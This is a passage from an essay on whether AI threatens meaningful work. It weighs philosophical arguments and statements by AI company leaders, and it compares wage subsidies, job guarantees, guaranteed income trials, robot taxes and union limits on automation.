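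Susskind argues that the connection between work and meaning depends on the person, the job and the period. Ancient Thebes barred people from office if they had been in trade within the previous ten years, and Aristotle thought a tradesman's life unfit for a citizen. When a survey asked adults in seventeen rich countries what made their lives meaningful, only a quarter mentioned their occupation. The others may still find meaning in work, because people asked an open question name what comes to mind first. In Britain, almost 40 percent of people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

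Susskind concludes that work can be a source of meaning but isn't a necessary one. He suspects that people find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing. The economist Daron Acemoglu replies that it would be imprudent to expect most of today's workers, or perhaps even their children, to adapt smoothly to a world without work.

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) develops that reply for the transitional period, when many people have lost their jobs and many others still have one. He grants that meaning could come from other sources, perhaps better ones, but argues that this is little comfort to people whose lives already depend on work.

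One reason is social. Jobs give people access to organizations through which they can affect the world. A laid-off engineer, for example, can't build a bridge alone. The shame of being out of work while others have jobs adds to the loss.

The other reason is personal. Scripter draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so close to a person's identity that it gives them a reason to go on living. Such projects take years to form, and nobody can adopt a new one just by deciding to. A trucker who loves life on the road may know that volunteering is worthwhile without finding it meaningful himself. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as trucking itself, a "meaning wipe". AI could cause both at once, leaving people little time to adapt and nothing similar to move to.

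This is a good answer to anyone who thinks hobbies solve the problem, but it is a poor argument for creating jobs. A guaranteed job planting trees wouldn't give the trucker his old life back any more than a choir would, and Scripter himself says the loss can be just as real when new jobs replace old ones. His argument better supports slowing automation, which he is sympathetic to, or letting today's truckers keep working until they retire. But if firms keep hiring under such protection, a 22-year-old who starts trucking may build his identity on a job that will disappear when he is 40. Scripter also concedes that people who have never known work may have nothing to grieve.

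### Whether the state may favor work

Liberals object that a state should not decide for its citizens how to live. Susskind explains this principle, "neutrality", through the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought people wanted meaningful work, but he left it off his list of "primary goods", the things a just society distributes because they are useful for almost any plan of life. Including it would have ranked a life of work above a life devoted to family or community. He later accepted that government could act as employer of last resort, because people with no chance of meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to society.

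Susskind thinks AI will make it impossible for governments to stay neutral between work and other ways of life. While there are plenty of jobs, a government can let individuals choose between them. When jobs run short, it favors work if it creates jobs and favors other ways of life if it doesn't. A liberal might answer that policies always help some ways of life more than others, and that neutrality only forbids the government from aiming to do so. Susskind replies that even this weaker rule will fail, because nobody can make a full case for a universal basic income over a job guarantee, or the reverse, without a view of what makes a life good.

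He is less convincing about a basic income than about a job guarantee. A government can give people money because it doesn't know how they should live, and a recipient can spend it on tools as easily as on holidays. But money won't get her a job on a hospital ward if no hospital is hiring. So a government that wants to let her choose how to live has some reason to offer jobs alongside the income.

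People who think politics should serve the common good reject neutrality. Governments teach children to swim and keep museums free because they think these things are good for people. Work may also offer something people can't get through individual choice, because nobody can decide alone to live in a community where most people work. Santiago Mejia, whose argument Scripter builds on, describes paid work as an ideal around which Western societies organize life and judge who is respectable. If the ideal disappears, people who would have wanted to live by it can't choose it on their own.

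This reply resembles the economist's case for correcting an externality, and it doesn't assume that officials know better than citizens what is good for them. But the same ideal also shames people without jobs, which counts against the reply. Holding back machines also strengthens the liberal objection. A ban on better diagnostic software, for example, imposes the government's view of work on patients, who may get a worse diagnosis.

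Another argument for work appeals to fairness and doesn't depend on any view of the good life. If others have to work so that I can eat, I should do my share. The philosopher Michael Cholbi finds some arguments for a duty to work convincing, but maintains that the vast majority of people in advanced industrial societies have no such duty. AI would weaken the fairness argument further, because when machines grow the food, someone who doesn't work leaves no extra work for others.

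### The idle machine

The political theorist Jon Elster argued in 1988 that jobs created to give people self-respect can't give it to them. In his view, self-respect is a by-product of doing something useful, and people get it from a job partly because somebody wants what they produce. If the government creates a job for the worker's sake, he can see that nobody wanted the product enough to pay for it.

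Elster also doubted that a right to work was feasible. According to Quartz's *The idea that everyone should have a job is so common*, he thought it could work only for short, labor-intensive, low-skill jobs, like the public works of the Great Depression. He didn't think such jobs would satisfy the desire to contribute to other people's lives, and he compared them to a labor camp.

The Depression is an awkward example for Elster, because Roosevelt's programs built roads, bridges and schools that Americans used for decades. A man who had built a bridge could be proud of it even though the government hired him because he was out of work. Elster's argument works against jobs whose product nobody needs, but not against jobs that meet a need, even if someone created them out of concern for the worker.

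AI removes that escape, because a machine could meet the need. Suppose the government pays a man to wash a hospital's sheets by hand while a working washing machine stands idle beside him. The patients need the clean sheets he provides, but they would have had them anyway if someone had turned on the machine.

A surgeon who saves a patient has made a contribution even if a colleague could have operated instead, because she frees that colleague to treat someone else or go home. The man with the sheets doesn't free anyone. The hospital is doing him a favor by leaving the machine off so that he has something to do.

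Cordasco and Véliz similarly argue that workers can't take the same pride in their usefulness once they know that a policy against using AI is artificially preserving it. They distinguish four sources of self-esteem in work: supporting oneself and one's family, gaining status, doing what one is especially suited to do, and serving some larger good. As in Gans's model, the existence of AI does harm even if no one uses it. Society could avoid this by stopping AI development altogether, but Cordasco and Véliz think rival countries would never agree to that, and that it would mean giving up too much that could relieve suffering.

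The loss is greater for some of the four sources than for others. The man who washes the sheets still earns a wage, and he may take pride in washing them well, just as a knitter takes pride in making a sweater she could have bought. He would find it hardest to believe that the hospital needs him.

He might also not think about the machine. Cordasco and Véliz consider whether workers would convince themselves that they are important, and reject this as a reason to hold AI back. The Rohingya experiment suggests that a job may help the worker even if the work isn't needed. But anyone who relies on this has changed the argument, because if *feeling* useful is enough, a good life doesn't require real contribution, and Danaher's games might work as well as a job.

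John Paul II could still say that a man expresses his humanity by washing a hospital's sheets by hand while a machine that could wash them sits idle. But the man would also express his humanity by restoring a boat in his garden, which doesn't require a hospital to leave its machine unused.

A protected job can be a real contribution when there is a reason to want a human in it besides the benefit to the worker. Citizens may want a human judge because they think a person should answer for sending someone to prison. A law that requires human judges for that reason doesn't turn the judge's job into charity. This argument applies to some important jobs, but not to most bookkeeping or truck driving.

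### What the heads of AI companies have said

In a 2023 interview with British prime minister Rishi Sunak, quoted by Scripter, Elon Musk predicted that no job would be needed and asked how people would find meaning with a "magic genie" that could do everything. He has since called for a "universal high income". In November 2025 he said that work would become optional, like playing sports or growing vegetables in the backyard. So he takes seriously the idea that people need to be needed, but he doesn't propose keeping jobs for that purpose.

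Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects the idea more firmly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that a task isn't meaningless just because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't mind. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. On income, he suggested in the same essay that even a large universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wanted society to break the link between economic value and self-worth.

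Amodei's comparison with people who aren't the best at what they do overlooks scarcity. An average plumber is needed because the best plumber can't be in every house at once, but copies of an AI system can. His argument is stronger for hobbies and friendships, since people don't pursue them to meet a shortage.

Sam Altman of OpenAI expects people to keep having jobs of some kind, although he said in 2025 that some categories of work would be "totally, totally gone". In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and that future jobs may look just as fake to us while feeling important to the people who do them. He comes close to saying that a job can be satisfying without being necessary. But a dentist's work would be valuable even if a medieval farmer couldn't see why, so the comparison is weak evidence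 about jobs that a machine could do better. To share the wealth from AI, Altman suggested in 2021 taxing large companies and land to give every adult a yearly payment, and in 2024 he floated giving everyone a share of computing power instead of cash.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that distributing the gains from AI might be easier than replacing the meaning and purpose people get from their jobs. He was still optimistic that people could find purpose elsewhere, because they already do many things, from extreme sports to art, that have little to do with economic gain.

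In these statements, none of the four men asks governments to hold machines back to preserve people's jobs. Their companies would lose business if governments did, so their confidence that people will find meaning elsewhere is weak evidence that people will. They also have some of the most absorbing jobs in the world. Susskind, whom Scripter quotes on this point, has written that a basic income might look like "hush money", or even an attempt to monopolize a source of meaning.

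## Policies that keep people in work, compared with paying them an income

### Payments tied to work

A government that wants people to have work as well as income can subsidize their wages. Cass proposes adding a subsidy to every paycheck. The government would set a target wage and pay half the gap between that target and what the employer offers. With a target of $15 an hour, a warehouse worker earning $9 an hour would get another $3 an hour.

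With a wage subsidy, the employer still pays most of the worker's wage, so somebody wants the work done, and Elster's complaint about jobs created for the worker's sake doesn't apply. The worker keeps his colleagues, his routine and the pride of supporting a family. But the subsidy won't make a dull job interesting, and employers can keep part of it by offering lower wages.

Cass's subsidy would also cost more as AI improved. If machines pushed the worker's market wage down to $1, the government would pay $7 an hour, more than twice as much as before, and he would earn $8 instead of $12. The amount depends on how low the wage is, not on who else benefits from the work or what the worker misjudges, so it isn't aimed at the two problems that Korinek and Juelfs think could justify a subsidy.

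In *A World Without Work* (2020), Susskind proposed a conditional basic income, which doesn't depend on employers. People without jobs would receive a regular payment, and those who were able would do something their community valued in return, such as caring for a neighbor or teaching. He worries about solidarity, because people with jobs visibly contribute through their work and taxes and may resent supporting others who seem to give nothing back.

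Paying people an income on condition that they contribute in some way could provide structure, company and recognition even if no firm was hiring. But someone would have to decide which activities count, such as writing poetry, and check that people had done them. Anyone who failed the test would lose their income. The government could avoid that by giving everyone an unconditional minimum and paying extra for contributions, though taxpayers who resent idleness could still object to the minimum.

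### A guaranteed job or a guaranteed income

Under a job guarantee, the government finds or creates jobs for people. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes Marienthal, the town Jahoda studied in the 1930s. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered work to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, renovation and childcare. They earned the minimum wage for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, which was less than half the local average. Everyone who was offered a job accepted it, although they could have refused without losing their benefits.

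The program tried to fit jobs to people. A 60-year-old man with several degrees, who had sent out more than 600 applications in three years, began archiving Marienthal's history with the local museum. A former canteen worker started doing office work at a funeral parlor and ended up painting its urns as well.

Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories, and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the first group had started work, its members had €392 a month more than those still waiting. They also scored 0.73 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58. An index of the benefits Jahoda described, including pay, was 0.68 for the first group and 0.57 for the second. It had six parts:

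| Benefit (0 to 1, higher is better) | Still waiting | Working | Chance of a gain this large if the job had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |

Only 43 people answered these questions, so the estimates are rough. The gains in time structure, social contact and purpose, which Kasy and Lehner list as large in their conclusion, are the ones that could most easily be due to chance. The largest gain was in freedom from money worries, which accounts for about 30% of the rise in the index. Anxiety and depression showed no clear change.

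To test whether the program took jobs from other people, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of similar towns chosen to match Gramatneusiedl's unemployment rate over the previous ten years. They fixed the weights before the program started. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1 percent of the working-age population, a larger drop than in any of 25 comparison towns. Short-term unemployment didn't clearly rise. The researchers would probably have detected it if each new job had destroyed an existing one, but they could have missed a smaller effect. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but many towns without a program showed gaps at least as large.

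Over three and a half years, participants spent 555 more days in employment than similar people in other towns. Subsidized jobs accounted for 518 of those days, so the guarantee did little to move people into ordinary jobs. Some private employers won't hire a long-term unemployed person even with a large wage subsidy. The employment service paid them all of a participant's labor costs for three months and two thirds for the next nine, but only 22 people got jobs that way, compared with 45 at the social enterprise.

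The guarantee's net cost was lower than its wage bill because participants stopped drawing most of their unemployment benefits. Public spending per person was €1,092 a month, compared with €850 in the comparison towns. Up to the end of 2022, when the program was most expensive, it raised public costs by €388 a month per participant and each participant's income by €390.

For the same money, the government could have left the participants unemployed and given each of them about €390 more a month. Kasy and Lehner had no group that received this offer, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the work. They doubt that the money explains it, partly because an American study of cash payments found no gain in psychological wellbeing. The Rohingya experiment, which included a cash group, supports their view. The savings on benefits depend on whom the guarantee employs. The state was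 already supporting these participants, but a guarantee that attracted workers from ordinary jobs would save much less.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, tested paying people an unconditional income in Texas and Illinois. They randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

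Recipients worked one or two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents. Leisure time increased the most, and the researchers could rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients didn't find better jobs either. These results are disappointing for anyone who expects people to use free time for useful projects, though leisure can include band practice and seeing friends.

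Recipients reported higher wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. In Gramatneusiedl the gains had mostly lasted when the researchers returned in February 2022, but even the first participants had been working for only about 14 months. A guaranteed job may improve wellbeing for longer than cash does, but this follow-up came too early to show this.

Cash also gives people choices that a wellbeing score may not capture. OpenResearch, the nonprofit that led the American study, emphasizes that recipients had more freedom to make decisions such as moving to another neighborhood. It also acknowledges that $1,000 a month can't cure a chronic illness or create a childcare place where none exists. Hiring people to provide childcare could help with the lack of places.

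### State jobs on a national scale

The Gulf states have come closer to guaranteeing jobs for all their citizens. In 2001 most employed over 60 percent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. They caution that these public jobs offered unusually high pay and light workloads, so the workers may have enjoyed the money and free time as much as the work.

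The government jobs were attractive enough that many young citizens stayed unemployed while waiting for one. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments struggled to move people into lower-paying private firms. When states cut subsidies on necessities and people protested, the authorities often responded with repression. Chan and colleagues treat this as a warning about depending on the state for work. But the warning applies at least as much to a basic income, because a government that pays everyone's living costs can threaten to stop paying.

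Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks governments should still aim for jobs. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) criticizes both UBI and newer plans for an "AI dividend", which would give everyone cash or shares from the profits of AI. He agrees that the public should share large gains from AI, but argues that these plans undervalue the purpose people get from work, use up money that could create jobs, and fail to account for how full employment raises wages and how many people are needed in care and public service.

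The argument that competition for workers improves their pay and treatment holds while employers need people. If a nurse can easily find a job at another hospital, her current one has to treat her well. But if a machine could replace her, the hospital wouldn't have to compete for her. A basic income could then protect her better, because she could afford to quit. Both a basic income and a huge public jobs program could crowd out other spending, and the jobs program would leave less money for cash payments.

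Sperling's best argument is political. Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks to the unemployed could be much cheaper than housing, feeding and supervising them in work programs. Roosevelt chose the programs anyway, partly because he thought taxpayers would support people who were doing their share. The choice seems to have benefited the workers too. Research cited by Sperling, and by Chan and colleagues, found that young men in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which hired them for conservation work, earned 4.6 percent more over their lifetimes. Chan and colleagues add that the men lived about a year longer.

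Sperling wants to count extensive caregiving and public service as work and reward them, which is close to Susskind's position. He doesn't defend harsh work requirements, so his disagreement with supporters of a basic income is largely about people who do no paid work, caregiving or public service.

### What these trials can't show

All of these programs ran in economies where most people were expected to have ordinary jobs. The American payments ended after three years, so recipients had good reason to keep their careers. Nearly everyone they knew worked or was looking for work. If the shame of being jobless fades when jobs disappear, a permanent income could do more for people's wellbeing than the three-year payments did in Texas and Illinois.

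A job guarantee might do less once AI can do the work. Participants in Gramatneusiedl proposed building a bike trail and helping elderly residents, which gave their neighbors something they might not otherwise have had. If machines could do both at almost no cost, the participants would have less reason to feel useful. Members of the Civilian Conservation Corps could also apply what they had learned to later jobs, a benefit that depends on there being later jobs.

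Small trials also leave taxes and prices almost unchanged. A job guarantee for a hundred Austrians can't show what would happen to private firms if half the country could take a government job instead.

### Taxing robots

Instead of paying for jobs, a government can make it more expensive to replace people, for example by taxing robots. A robot tax can raise revenue or slow automation, but it can't do much of both. If the tax deters a factory from buying a robot, the government collects nothing on it. If the factory buys the robot anyway, the government gets the money, but the worker may still lose his job. Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 to make up for the income tax that displaced workers would no longer pay.

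Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reject that reason, because in their model automation increases output and total tax revenue. They defend a robot tax as a way to help workers in routine jobs, which robots can do, at the expense of workers in other jobs, whom robots make more productive.

The government can see people's incomes but not their abilities. Suppose a machine operator earns $20 an hour and an engineer $60, and the government wants to help people who earn $30,000 a year. The operator has to work 1,500 hours to earn that much, but the engineer could do it in 500 and collect the same help. The government therefore has to keep its help modest so that engineers don't cut their hours to get it. A robot tax raises the operator's wage relative to the engineer's, which gives engineers less reason to cut their hours and lets the government be more generous,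 but society loses some of what the robots would have produced.

That exchange is worthwhile only for a few decades. Older routine workers chose their occupation long ago and can't retrain, so helping them doesn't change anyone's career. Young people are still choosing, and generous support for routine workers would discourage them from training for other work. Using American data, Rebelo and colleagues calculate an optimal tax of 5.1 percent in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. It then falls to zero because the older workers have retired. A government would have to commit to this schedule in advance, because by then another generation would be stuck in routine jobs and it would be tempted to help them too.

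In their summary for VoxEU, the three economists argue that automation is different because of its speed. In many earlier upheavals, older workers kept their jobs and their children adapted. A temporary tax brings today's older workers closer to that position. But the model assumes that young people can train for work that robots don't do. It also treats work only as a burden to the worker, so it doesn't support preserving jobs for their meaning.

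American proposals have mostly focused on raising revenue. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff called for a robot tax on large companies to help workers harmed by AI. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), proposing a mass employment program. His plan would let machines take existing jobs and use a tax on AI to fund new ones. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the year's proposals on AI and work as "a soup, not a plan". Its own framework includes "brakes", measures that buy time for workers.

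### Steering AI toward workers

Governments could also try to change what developers build. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend people's judgment and help them learn new skills, but that firms and developers neglect these uses because they have the wrong incentives, past investment in automation encourages more of it, and the industry is ideologically attached to replacing people.

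Acemoglu and colleagues divide new technology into five kinds. It can make workers more productive, make existing machines more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. Only new tasks are clearly good for workers, because they create demand for expertise that nobody had before. The other kinds can help or hurt workers. Satellite navigation, for example, helped newcomers by letting them drive taxis without memorizing a city, but it hurt drivers who had spent years learning the streets.

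Their nine policy directions include investing in health care and education, enforcing antitrust law, giving workers property rights in their expertise, and reforming taxes. The tax reform may be the easiest to defend. Acemoglu and two other economists estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at over 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Narrowing that gap would reduce the tax advantage machines already have, without requiring the government to guess which inventions are good for people.

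Gans says he can't tell from the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues what pro-worker AI is, and would rather judge technology by whether it raises welfare and makes incomes more equal. The paper defines pro-worker AI as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. But scarce expertise is also expensive. If AI let a nurse do what only a specialist can do now, the specialist might lose income while thousands of patients got treatment sooner.

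Steering could protect more of what people value in work than a wage subsidy does, because someone doing a new task that machines can't do knows that others actually need her. But this lasts only until machines can do the task. If AI can learn each new task as quickly as people can, inventing tasks creates more work for AI. In a model by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the benefits of steering rise at first as technology devalues labor, then decline past a certain point, after which they find that governments should rely more on redistribution. They also suggest that innovation should then aim more at human wellbeing than at workers' productivity. A government could still favor AI that enriches people's hobbies or friendships, even if it could no longer preserve their jobs.

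### Union agreements and human-operator rules

Dockworkers on America's East and Gulf coasts have used their union contract to slow automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, won a six-year agreement that runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated terminals and lets employers introduce semi-automated cranes only if they guarantee union jobs. Dockworkers keep their crews, their status and some of the best-paid manual work in the country.

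Shippers are the first to pay for a ban on port automation, and they pass some of the cost on to anyone who buys imported goods. This cost never appears in a government budget, so voters can't easily compare it with the cost of a basic income. It may be small for now, since the International Transport Forum reported in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. It will rise if AI makes automated ports much more productive.

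The Teamsters union has sought similar protection from legislators. In 2023 and 2024 California's legislature passed bills requiring a trained human operator in driverless trucks weighing over 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a law would remove most of the reason to automate, because the company would still have to pay someone to be in the cab. It would preserve the trucker's wage and his life on the road, but he would spend much of his day watching a machine drive. His work would be valuable if he prevented crashes, but if the truck were as safe without him, the public would be paying him only to ride in it.

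A law like this covers whoever holds the job, so it protects both present and future truckers. Dockworkers' unions made a different bargain when shipping containers arrived. In 1960 the West Coast union let employers bring in machines in return for early retirement money and layoff protection for its fully registered members. Newer and casual workers got much less. In New York, employers later guaranteed eligible longshoremen a yearly income as long as they made themselves available, even if there was no work. The guarantee did not help the young men who would once have followed their fathers onto the docks.
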